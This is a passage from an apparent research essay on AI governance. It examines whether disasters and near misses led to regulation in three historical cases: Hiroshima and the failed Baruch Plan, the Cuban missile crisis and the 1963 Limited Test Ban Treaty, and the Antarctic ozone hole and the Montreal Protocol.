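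Zaidi and Dafoe wrote the study to draw lessons for powerful technologies such as AI, and some of these are more hopeful. A proposal for an international body to own an entire dangerous industry would normally sound absurd, but in 1946 it became the basis of American policy. They attribute this partly to fear of the bomb, but also to the war that had just ended, the new institutions that followed it and the scientists who campaigned for control, so the bombings don't fully explain even the offer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that later writers on AI tend to treat Baruch's failure as a warning, although Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control.

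### How the bombings fed the race

The bombings made people want the bomb controlled, but they also made governments want one of their own. After Hiroshima the Soviet Union accelerated its project and Britain restarted the one it had paused during the war. In an interview for American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway said that Stalin and the Soviet leadership saw the bombing as directed against them. Stalin saw a rival that had a working weapon and was willing to use it, but he does not seem to have been frightened by the weapon's destructive power as campaigners were.

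Even within one country, the same fear could support opposite policies. In American surveys from September 1945, about 70 per cent of respondents did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. In October, 67 per cent wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17 per cent supported control through the Security Council. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that the choice was between an enforceable world agreement outlawing atomic weapons and "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its dependable allies. Anyone who accepted that choice and then lost faith in an agreement had a reason to support building more bombs.

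The demand for bombs was easier to meet than the demand for control, because a government could order a bomb programme on its own authority but needed its rival's consent for control. Stalin did not have to wait for a commission, and the Americans kept producing bombs while theirs was meeting. Each programme then gave the other side another reason for distrust. In February 1946, four months before Baruch presented his plan, news of Soviet atomic spies turned many Americans against cooperation. This shock was much less deadly than Hiroshima, but it pushed policy towards secrecy.

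It also mattered that the dead were mostly in Japan, which had no seat in the negotiations. None of the governments whose consent was needed had lost a city to the bomb. Many Americans associated it with victory, since Japan announced its surrender six days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Washington and Moscow may also have understood the bombings differently, with Washington seeing a way to end a war and Moscow seeing a threat.

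The best-supported claim is that the bombings sped up an arms race that was likely anyway. The Soviet Union already had a bomb project, and its spies had been collecting American atomic secrets since 1943. Stalin would probably have wanted the weapon even if the United States had tested it but never used it. The US secrecy policy did not hold. On 12 August 1945 the US government published a technical account of its bomb project, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in translation.

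The race then produced a shock of its own. The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American military planners. Washington responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952. (Whether an AI disaster would speed up a race in the same way comes up in a later section.)

### The treaty that came 23 years later

A defender of the disaster theory can reply that the bombings did produce rules, but slowly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections to check that they were not diverting civilian material to bombs. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, but the treaty set no deadline for disarming.

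In their 1945 declaration, Truman, Attlee and King had already called for safeguards by inspection, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, eventually provided them. The agency was much weaker than the authority Oppenheimer had designed, because it did not own the dangerous parts of the world's nuclear industry. The memory of Hiroshima may well have helped keep international control under discussion, though nobody can say how much.

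But the treaty also had more recent causes. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that would forgo the bomb, and reactors spread to dozens of countries. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) links the need for a global framework to this spread and to the growing number of countries with nuclear weapons. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Cuban missile crisis and the 1963 test ban also preceded the treaty. By then the United States and the Soviet Union both had large arsenals and a shared interest in keeping other countries from building their own. They did not share that interest in 1946, when the Soviet Union was still trying to build its first bomb.

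The 1968 treaty was also much narrower than either side's 1946 proposal. Baruch and Gromyko had both offered, at least on paper, to abolish atomic weapons everywhere, while the treaty left the two largest arsenals in place and mainly restricted countries without the bomb. The treaty is weak evidence that the shock of 1945 led to arms control, since nearly any treaty will have some disaster in the 23 years before it. The delay was also harmful, because the number of countries that had tested a nuclear weapon rose from one to five between the bombings and the treaty.

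## The Cuban missile crisis and the 1963 test ban

The Cuban missile crisis is the standard example of a near miss that led to arms control. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. Just over nine months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

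The Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima, whereas the missile crisis killed very few people and a treaty followed within a year. One explanation is that the leaders who had to agree to the treaty had been frightened by the crisis themselves. At most, though, the crisis explains why the Soviet Union accepted in 1963 roughly what it had rejected in 1962. It does not explain where the treaty came from, because the test ban talks were already four years old when the crisis began, and two months earlier the United States and Britain had proposed a draft ban on the same three kinds of test.

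### Fallout and the first attempts at a ban

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024), planners expected a yield of about six megatons but got 15, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The wind also shifted. ICAAD's *The Bravo Accident* counts 239 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, among those significantly exposed to fallout. According to Brookings, the boat was around 80 miles from the explosion, and one of its crew died. On Rongelap Atoll, many people mistook the radioactive powder for snow and played in it.

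Bravo fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the missile crisis does, since it harmed identifiable people. It caused worldwide outrage and pressure to ban tests, but testing continued and the ban took nine more years. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The US Atomic Energy Commission publicly denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. A government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Nobody could identify most of those victims, so campaigners relied on cases like the Lucky Dragon.

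President Eisenhower saw early that nuclear testing was doing diplomatic damage. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. But he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to keep testing, and little happened until the Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was halting its tests.

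In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a test ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year if Britain and the Soviet Union did too. Negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October, and all three countries stopped testing after a last rush of tests.

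The negotiators could not agree on underground tests, because a small one produces much the same tremor as an earthquake. In 1960 they came fairly close to banning all tests except small underground ones, which they would have halted temporarily. Then, on 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that might have settled the remaining points collapsed. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States followed two weeks later. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, including a Soviet bomb of 50 megatons.

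Before the missile crisis, each side had proposed a ban covering only the atmosphere, space and the oceans, but on different terms. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered an atmospheric ban without inspectors in September 1961, and Khrushchev refused. In November the Soviet Union offered a ban in all three environments if everyone also stopped underground tests indefinitely, and the West refused because nobody would check compliance. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two drafts, one for a comprehensive ban with inspections and one for a ban in only the three environments. The Soviet Union quickly rejected both.

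The two leaders were closer to agreement than this suggests. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, a letter dated 28 September, Khrushchev (1962) agreed to a ban in the three environments if underground tests also stopped for a fixed period, such as five years, while talks on them continued. If the talks failed and the Americans resumed underground testing, he would feel free to test in the atmosphere again. Kennedy replied on 8 October, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that he could not ask the Senate to approve a treaty that might lapse in this way. But he thought a ban in the three environments was "within striking distance" and wanted it ready by 1 January 1963.

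Khrushchev was shipping missiles to Cuba when he wrote, so he may have wanted to keep Washington occupied. But his offer was close to the Soviet proposal of the previous November, so he didn't invent it for the occasion.

### From the crisis to the Senate vote

On 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he told Kennedy that he wanted to continue discussing nuclear weapons and disarmament. Kennedy replied at once and named the test ban as a priority. "Perhaps now, as we step back from danger, we can together make real progress," he wrote (quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*).

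The most direct link between the crisis and the talks is a letter Khrushchev sent on 19 December. He suggested that with the crisis over, it was possible to "solve a far simpler question", nuclear tests. He also offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory, after refusing any since late 1961. His letter and the American answer appear in Kennedy (1963), *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*.

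Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American figure. He understood that Arthur Dean, the US negotiator, had told a Soviet diplomat on 30 October that Washington would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and his interpreter backed him. It must have looked to Moscow as though the Americans had increased their demand as soon as Khrushchev met it.

| Date | The West asked for | The Soviet Union offered |
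|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The gap was even smaller than the table shows. Kennedy had authorised the head of his arms control agency to settle at five inspections, but at talks in New York in January 1963 the Soviet delegates refused to discuss any number above three. In March, Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one", and that the scientists who wanted inspections were part of a plan to bring in spies.

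Khrushchev had some grounds for suspecting that inspections would be used for spying. Eisenhower's officials had valued them partly for getting observers into the Soviet Union, and the KGB had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who was passing military secrets to the West. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". If that was his real worry, negotiating over whether to allow three inspections or five could not have helped much.

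In April 1963, Kennedy and Macmillan wrote jointly to Khrushchev. They suggested an inspection quota covering several years and offered to send senior envoys to Moscow (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). A press report at the time put the likely quota at slightly more than four inspections a year and said Khrushchev had hinted that he might withdraw his own offer (Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). Six months after the crisis, the talks on a comprehensive ban were moving further from agreement.

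Private meetings and a public speech improved the mood. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, had been meeting Khrushchev privately to help the two governments get past the dispute over numbers. On 10 June 1963, Kennedy called for an easing of the Cold War in a speech at American University in Washington. He announced talks in Moscow, to which Khrushchev had already agreed, and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt".

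Later that month the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. Their messages had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, and the hotline addressed that problem. It resulted more clearly from the crisis than the test ban did, but it was also much easier to agree on because it limited no weapons and needed no inspectors. The AI-incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is similar in these respects.

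On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, and no longer asked for a halt to underground tests. Until late that spring he had rejected such a ban outright. He also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, but the American envoy, Averell Harriman, soon reported that Khrushchev was ready to go ahead without one.

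When the Moscow talks opened on 15 July, Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, began by raising a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and would accept only the limited treaty, so the first meeting settled the main question. Much of the remaining negotiation was about how a country could leave the treaty. The Americans wanted the right to withdraw if another country, meaning chiefly China, carried out tests, but the Soviets refused to mention nuclear explosions in that clause. The two sides agreed to allow withdrawal over "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty.

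The three governments signed on 5 August, 21 days after the talks opened (ADST 2016, an oral history of American diplomacy). The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than it needed. It took effect on 10 October, less than a year after the crisis ended.

### Why leaving out underground tests settled the argument

A nuclear explosion in the open air is hard to hide because acoustic sensors can detect its pressure wave and aircraft can collect its radioactive debris far outside the testing country's borders. American acoustic sensors identified the Soviet test of September 1961 almost immediately. Khrushchev observed in his September 1962 letter that both sides already accepted national monitoring for tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

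Instruments could detect a tremor but often could not show whether an underground test had caused it, so the United States wanted inspections. The American figure of 20 a year was based on checking a fifth of the unexplained tremors above a certain strength, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors had picked tremors at random, a single secret test would have had a one-in-five chance of being inspected, and a country that tested five times would have had about a two-in-three chance of at least one inspection. With three inspections a year instead of 20, the chance for five tests drops to about one in seven. This difference is why both sides fought over seemingly small numbers, although in practice inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors.

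The Americans also worried that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern. In 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser warned him that this might weaken the signal of a 100-kiloton explosion by a factor of 200, making it look like half a kiloton. He estimated that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 tremors of at least that size a year. Hiding even a 10-kiloton test would have required a hole of around a million cubic metres. Several officials thought this absurd, but nobody could show that it was impossible. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

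By July 1962 an American research programme, Project Vela, had found that the earlier estimate of the number of small Soviet earthquakes was far too high. Fewer tremors could be mistaken for explosions, so the West could ask for fewer inspections and expect the same chance of detecting a violation. The Soviet Union concluded from the same data that inspections were unnecessary. The LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), an official American history, attributes the failure to reach a comprehensive treaty in 1963 to this disagreement.

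Leaving out underground tests let the two sides agree on a treaty without settling their dispute over inspections. No inspector had to enter the Soviet Union, and the Americans no longer had to trust Moscow about underground events they couldn't identify. Both militaries also gave up much less than they would have under a full ban. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had told him in 1962 that under an atmospheric ban the United States could go on testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

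The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate, argued in April 1963 that the country needed to test "in all environments" to stay ahead. They agreed to support the treaty after the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. Until 1993, the United States kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests.

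Both governments then routinely tested underground. By the usual counts, each carried out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, though over a longer period. Neither tested again at the rate of 1961–62. Some of these tests leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders, according to the National Security Archive (2013). France and China never signed, and together they carried out more than 70 atmospheric tests by 1980. Diplomats did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has not entered into force, as the Arms Control Association notes in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

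Burr and Montford still call the treaty a significant public health success because it ended atmospheric testing by the countries that did most of it. That seems right, but the treaty reduced fallout far more than it slowed the arms race, and the missile crisis had made people afraid of nuclear war rather than fallout.

### What the crisis changed

*The Option Space*, a newsletter that examines historical warning shots for lessons about AI, treats the hotline and the test ban as the first results of the crisis and says they became the "scaffolding" for later agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Burr and Montford are more cautious about the crisis's role. They think the danger made both sides more interested in a test ban, but they also describe how the talks failed afterwards and give much of the credit for reviving them to private letters and Kennedy's speech.

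The documents weaken the case that the crisis led to the treaty. In December 1962, Khrushchev linked his offer of inspections to the crisis, but he withdrew that offer before the treaty was signed. A different concession made the treaty possible: he stopped insisting on a halt to underground tests. He did this about eight months after the crisis, when the two sides had failed to agree on inspections, and in his July speech he justified it by accusing the West of using inspections to gather intelligence.

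The crisis could still have contributed indirectly. It may have made both leaders want an agreement enough to keep writing to each other after the January talks broke down, and Kennedy's speech might have sounded less sincere to Khrushchev a year earlier, before the crisis. A Soviet speech to the UN General Assembly in autumn 1963, reproduced in *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, listed the end of the crisis and the treaty as the two events that had improved the climate since the last session. This is weak evidence of a link, because the speech did not claim that one caused the other.

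Fear of fallout explains the subject of the treaty better than the missile crisis does. The Nuclear Museum quotes the scholars Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, who call the treaty "a direct response" to public and scientific concern about environmental damage. In a letter of 8 October 1962, a week before he learned of the missiles, Kennedy gave fallout as the reason a limited ban would be worth having. In Moscow, Khrushchev said a ban in the three environments met the demands of world opinion. But people had been afraid of fallout since 1954, so it alone doesn't explain why Khrushchev gave way in 1963.

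Better detection doesn't explain the timing either. It helped lower the Western demand from 20 inspections to seven, but the treaty required none. In 1961, monitoring in the three environments the treaty covered was already good enough for Kennedy and Macmillan to offer an atmospheric ban without inspections.

The split between the Soviet Union and China fits the timing best. In July 1963 a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow at about the same time as Harriman, for talks that went very badly. China was preparing its first nuclear test, and Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as "the only nation refusing to cooperate on this highly emotional subject". The wife of the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the American ambassador that the treaty would be a way to call Beijing "to account" when it tested. A CIA briefing from 30 July listed China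 among Khrushchev's motives, along with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons and easing tension in Europe, which could let him cut military spending.

These are mostly American guesses about Soviet thinking. When Harriman tried to interest Khrushchev in joint action against the Chinese programme, Khrushchev showed no concern and argued that China would be more restrained once it had the bomb. He may have been hiding his views, since he would hardly have wanted to tell an American that he feared a communist ally.

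These causes are also hard to separate. Refusing to sign could embarrass China only because people already hated fallout. The missile crisis probably made the Sino-Soviet split worse, because Beijing attacked Khrushchev for backing down over Cuba, and a worse split gave him more reason to settle with the United States.

A more sceptical view is that the treaty was not much of a turning point. *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty* (Mastny, 2008) asks whether it was a missed opportunity for détente, a lasting relaxation of tension. Students discussing the article in *An Abstract of Vojtech Masny’s “The 1963 Nuclear Test Ban Treaty”* take his answer to be that the United States should have pushed Khrushchev towards a broader agreement, although one doubts that Khrushchev wanted one. Their comments are a poor substitute for Mastny's own argument, but his question is a good one. If the crisis had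 changed how the two leaders saw the arms race, we might expect it to have led to more than a ban that still let both countries test underground.

### Whether a near miss can be enough

The best argument that a near miss can lead to arms control is that the missile crisis frightened the leaders whose consent was needed. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both faced the prospect of a war that would have destroyed their own countries. They could sign a test ban without agreeing on who had caused the crisis, because nuclear tests had not caused it. A treaty aimed at the causes would have restricted the stationing of missiles near a rival's territory. Instead, they signed the agreement that was nearest to completion, much as Congress, after Columbine, passed the measures it already had the votes for.

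By October 1962, negotiators already had a draft test ban treaty, a permanent committee in Geneva and four years of technical work on detection, and Kennedy and Khrushchev were corresponding privately. Without this preparation, the two leaders might have agreed on the hotline and little else.

The crisis was not enough by itself to produce a test ban, since the first round of talks after it failed. It is harder to say whether it was necessary. In early October 1962 the main remaining obstacle to a limited ban was Khrushchev's demand for a halt to underground tests. Even if he had never sent missiles to Cuba, he might have dropped that demand because of China and fallout, or he might have held out for years. The crisis most likely helped by making both leaders more willing to take political risks for a treaty whose terms they had mostly worked out already.

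The test ban is also a poor example of rules that came without harm, because the Bravo test had injured people and fallout was probably killing others. It does suggest that the harm can be far smaller than Hiroshima's. However, earlier confrontations between the same governments had damaged the negotiations. The U-2 incident ended the best chance of a deal in 1960, and the Berlin crisis helped to end the testing moratorium a year later. Someone who had studied only those two confrontations would have expected the missile crisis to prevent a test ban.

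## The Antarctic ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was the first treaty to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone there absorbs ultraviolet light that can damage DNA and cause cancer. Governments signed the treaty 28 months after British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Popular accounts directly link the treaty to that report. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* says world leaders "sprang into action" once they learned of the hole.

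According to the same article, governments had adopted a framework treaty in Vienna two months before the British team published. The order of events matters because several possible causes of the protocol occurred within a few years of each other.

| Date | Event | International limit on CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Two chemists publish the theory that CFCs destroy ozone | none |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention | none |
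| May 1985 | British team reports the ozone hole | none |
| December 1986 | Talks on a protocol open | none |
| September 1987 | States sign the Montreal Protocol | production to fall by half over about ten years |
| March 1988 | Scientific panel blames CFCs for the hole | unchanged |
| June 1990 | London amendments | production to end by 2000 |

### Eleven years before the hole

The two chemists were Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam because the chemicals were cheap, stable, non-flammable and non-toxic. Molina and Rowland realised that almost nothing destroys such stable molecules in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives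 the reaction, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

American consumers acted on the theory before their government did. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax, a household products company, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in aerosols, and others followed. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it could regulate any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger public health, so the agency didn't have to prove that the damage was happening. A national ban on non-essential aerosol uses came in 1978, according to the Rapid Transition Alliance. European governments rejected the American approach, and their companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

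Concern then faded. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 per cent, but lowered the estimate to 2 to 4 per cent in its reports of 1982 and 1983. The Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, stopped funding its research on substitutes.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a plan on ozone in 1977 and decided in 1981 to have a convention drafted, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. The resulting Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research, monitoring and cooperation, and disappointed many people because it contained no controls. But a group of countries that wanted controls, which the United States had joined in 1983, won authority for UNEP to hold technical workshops and resume talks on a protocol. They aimed to finish within two years,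 according to *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (Grevsmühl and Briday, 2023).

Governments already had a forum and a rough deadline when the British article appeared, and they missed the deadline by only about six months. This is the best evidence against the idea that the hole produced the treaty. But a deadline doesn't guarantee an agreement, and opponents had just kept controls out of the Vienna text.

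### A loss that nobody could explain

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published their findings in *Nature* in May 1985. Over Halley Bay, a British station in Antarctica, ozone in September and October was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. It recovered towards the end of each spring and collapsed again the next year. ("Hole" is a metaphor, since some ozone always remained.)

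Scientists had expected the ozone layer to thin slowly and slightly around the world. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later told the Senate that the British team had hesitated to publish because the numbers seemed too fantastic. Benedick (2005) added in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that satellites had missed the loss because their computers automatically rejected such low readings as errors. That explanation seems too simple, since a NASA group had drawn experimental maps of the decline by late 1984. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled, from 0.6 to over two parts per billion, before it had any visible effect on ozone.

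This explanation came later. In 1985 scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or something natural, such as unusual air circulation, caused the hole. They also had no evidence that it had injured or killed anyone. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Nobody had evidence that more ultraviolet light was reaching the ground, and the few existing measurements showed less. Estimates of extra skin cancers were very uncertain forecasts. The hole therefore fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event only because he includes events that suggest future harm.

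The formal talks took nine months, according to the National Security Archive (2024). The protocol covered eight chemicals, some of them CFCs and the rest halons, which are used mainly to put out fires. It required a 50 per cent cut in CFC production over roughly a decade. The EPA and environmental groups had wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, and EPA officials had said that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from accumulating. By that estimate, chlorine would keep accumulating under the 1987 treaty, but more slowly.

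### Whether the negotiators ignored the hole

Benedick calls the protocol preventive action rather than a response to harmful events. He says that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, because it didn't fit their models and might have had natural causes. The American delegation therefore relied on predictions of gradual, worldwide depletion. This was sensible, because if the case for a treaty had depended on the hole and it had turned out to be natural, opponents could have dismissed everything else too.

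The records support Benedick. Grevsmühl and Briday, who disagree with his conclusion, say that many government sources and interviews confirm the strategy. They also quote Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, who found that all records of the negotiations were consistent with it. Unlike Benedick, Parson has no obvious reason to prefer a story in which diplomats showed unusual foresight. Scientists were flying research aircraft over Antarctica while delegates settled the final text in Montreal, but nobody gave the delegates the latest findings. The scientists presented those findings in Washington on 30 September, two weeks after the signing.

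In *Ozone discourses*, Litfin (1994) examines how people interpreted the science and the "knowledge brokers" who carried it from researchers to officials. She argues that the hole created a "sense of crisis" that made precaution seem reasonable. On this view, the hole could influence negotiators even if they kept it off the agenda.

Grevsmühl and Briday cite a delegate who recalled that Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who chaired the international assessment of ozone science, showed pictures of the hole at the start of the Montreal negotiations. The delegate compared the official exclusion of the hole to a judge striking a remark from the record after the jury has heard it. Watson said in an interview that the images had made an impression on negotiators, especially those from the European Community, the main opponent of controls.

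NASA had deliberately made the images striking. Its scientists sorted 140,000 daily readings into a few bands of vivid colour, which made a gradual decline look like a hole with an edge. The *New York Times* printed a map in November 1985, and television viewers later saw the hole swirling over the whole continent. A documentary about it aired in Britain on 3 September 1987, less than two weeks before the Montreal Protocol was signed.

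It is hard to say how much any of this mattered, and Grevsmühl and Briday admit that they cannot quantify the effect. The evidence about the delegates consists mostly of recollections, and showing a delegate a picture does not prove that it changed his government's instructions. Press coverage was also fairly thin, and the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters got far more attention. *New Scientist* wrote often about ozone between the discovery and the treaty, but it printed no images of the hole with those articles.

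Benedick and Litfin can both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. He describes the arguments that delegates used, and she is more interested in what they had come to fear. It is more useful to ask who changed position after May 1985. The US government had been pushing for controls since 1983, so the hole cannot explain its original position, although it may have helped supporters of controls defend that position at home. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union did make concessions, and Watson's testimony is at least some evidence that the hole influenced the Europeans. The evidence that it influenced DuPont is better, but that influence seems to have come through American politics.

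### Why DuPont wanted a treaty

In spring 1986, environmental groups in the United States called for immediate cuts in CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe say the image of a hole attracted attention that a "decreasing trend" never could have, and they call it a political trigger "even if it was not a scientific one". The EPA already had the legal power to act. Morris (2021) notes in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* that, after a petition by the environmental lawyer Alan Miller, the agency had also been required to produce a plan to protect the ozone layer.

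American producers therefore faced the prospect of strict rules at home that would not apply to their foreign competitors. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that the aerosol ban, an earlier rule of this kind, had cost the producers 20 per cent of the world market. An international agreement would at least restrict their competitors too.

In June 1986, two DuPont scientists began to review the evidence. Using the standard models of gradual depletion, they found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario. One of them, along with the head of the industry's lobbying group, believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless companies acted first. In September, three months before the protocol talks began, the lobbying group and then DuPont announced that they would accept international limits. The ozone hole had probably made the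 threat of regulation more credible, though it was not part of the scientific case inside DuPont.

DuPont also stood to make money from regulation, and Maxwell and Briscoe describe the support for it as a coalition of "the green and the greedy". The most common CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and capital to make them. But customers would not pay more while ordinary CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs and create a market for the substitutes.

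Accounts differ on how ready the substitutes were. Some say DuPont already had profitable alternatives. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, it had identified several by the late 1970s but found them all too toxic or too expensive, and in 1986 the industry conceded only that it could develop substitutes within about five years. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s and resumed the search in 1986. In 1988, observers still did not expect the leading new refrigerant to be in commercial production before 1993. Benedick says the treaty's targets were at first beyond the best available technology.

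Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate the uses of CFCs. American companies had replaced them in most spray cans years earlier. For refrigerators, chemists knew which compounds were promising but could not yet make them on a commercial scale. For cleaning electronic circuit boards, the industry said it had no good replacement. Governments could thus promise with some confidence to halve production, since Europe could easily cut its use of CFCs in spray cans. But few people in industry thought CFCs could be eliminated.

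Other governments were harder to persuade. Company executives served on European delegations, and Benedick says his team came across an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. An Indian diplomat told him that ozone was a "rich man's problem". Some of Reagan's officials tried to reverse the American position in 1987 and claimed people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. After Congress and the press ridiculed the idea, Reagan personally decided in favour of strong controls.

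The protocol also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that refused to join. A producer that stayed out risked losing its customers in member countries, and an importer risked losing its suppliers. Each new member increased the trade that a country could lose by staying out. The negotiators took these restrictions seriously. The American responsible for them came from the US Trade Representative's office, and the State Department paid for the trips because that office's budget did not cover environmental talks (an ADST oral history). DuPont's support depended on assurances that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

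Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary for the Montreal Protocol. One successful case cannot establish that, but the ozone hole was discovered when a company with about a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity had reasons to welcome a treaty.

### From a 50 per cent cut to a ban

The 1987 Antarctic expedition found strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone, and recorded the worst seasonal loss up to then. On 15 March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, published a broader assessment. The panel attributed the hole to CFCs and halons, and found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already declined by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. The models behind the protocol had predicted no worldwide loss for at least another twenty years.

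The discovery of ozone loss over the northern hemisphere brought the danger closer to the governments whose consent mattered. Hardly anyone lives under the Antarctic hole, but the new losses were over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.

DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Hoechst, Germany's largest producer, endorsed an eventual phase-out that December, and the German government pressed the rest of the European Community to go faster. In 1989 the Community decided to end production of the CFCs covered by the protocol by 2000. President Bush made a similar commitment the next day, provided safe substitutes were available. In June 1990 the parties met in London and agreed to phase out CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride. They also set up a fund to help developing countries comply.

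Falkner thinks business decisions explain this tightening better than the science does. He points out that the panel did not tell governments what to do, and that DuPont could have insisted a 50 per cent cut was still a reasonable compromise. Instead, the company endorsed a ban, which made it hard for others to call one impossible. The companies that used CFCs also mattered. AT&T and a small Florida firm found that a solvent made from citrus fruit could clean circuit boards, and other electronics companies changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of the CFC used to clean the boards fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

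The panel's report probably determined the timing of DuPont's decision. By Falkner's account, producers and users alike rejected a complete phase-out in 1987 as technically and economically unfeasible, and substitutes cannot have improved much in the few days between the report and the decision. DuPont's atmospheric scientist Mac McFarland had sat on the panel, and he and a colleague recommended the change as soon as the report came out. Falkner is right that a scientific report could not replace CFCs in uses such as cleaning circuit boards, and DuPont's earlier turn towards substitutes made the decision easier.

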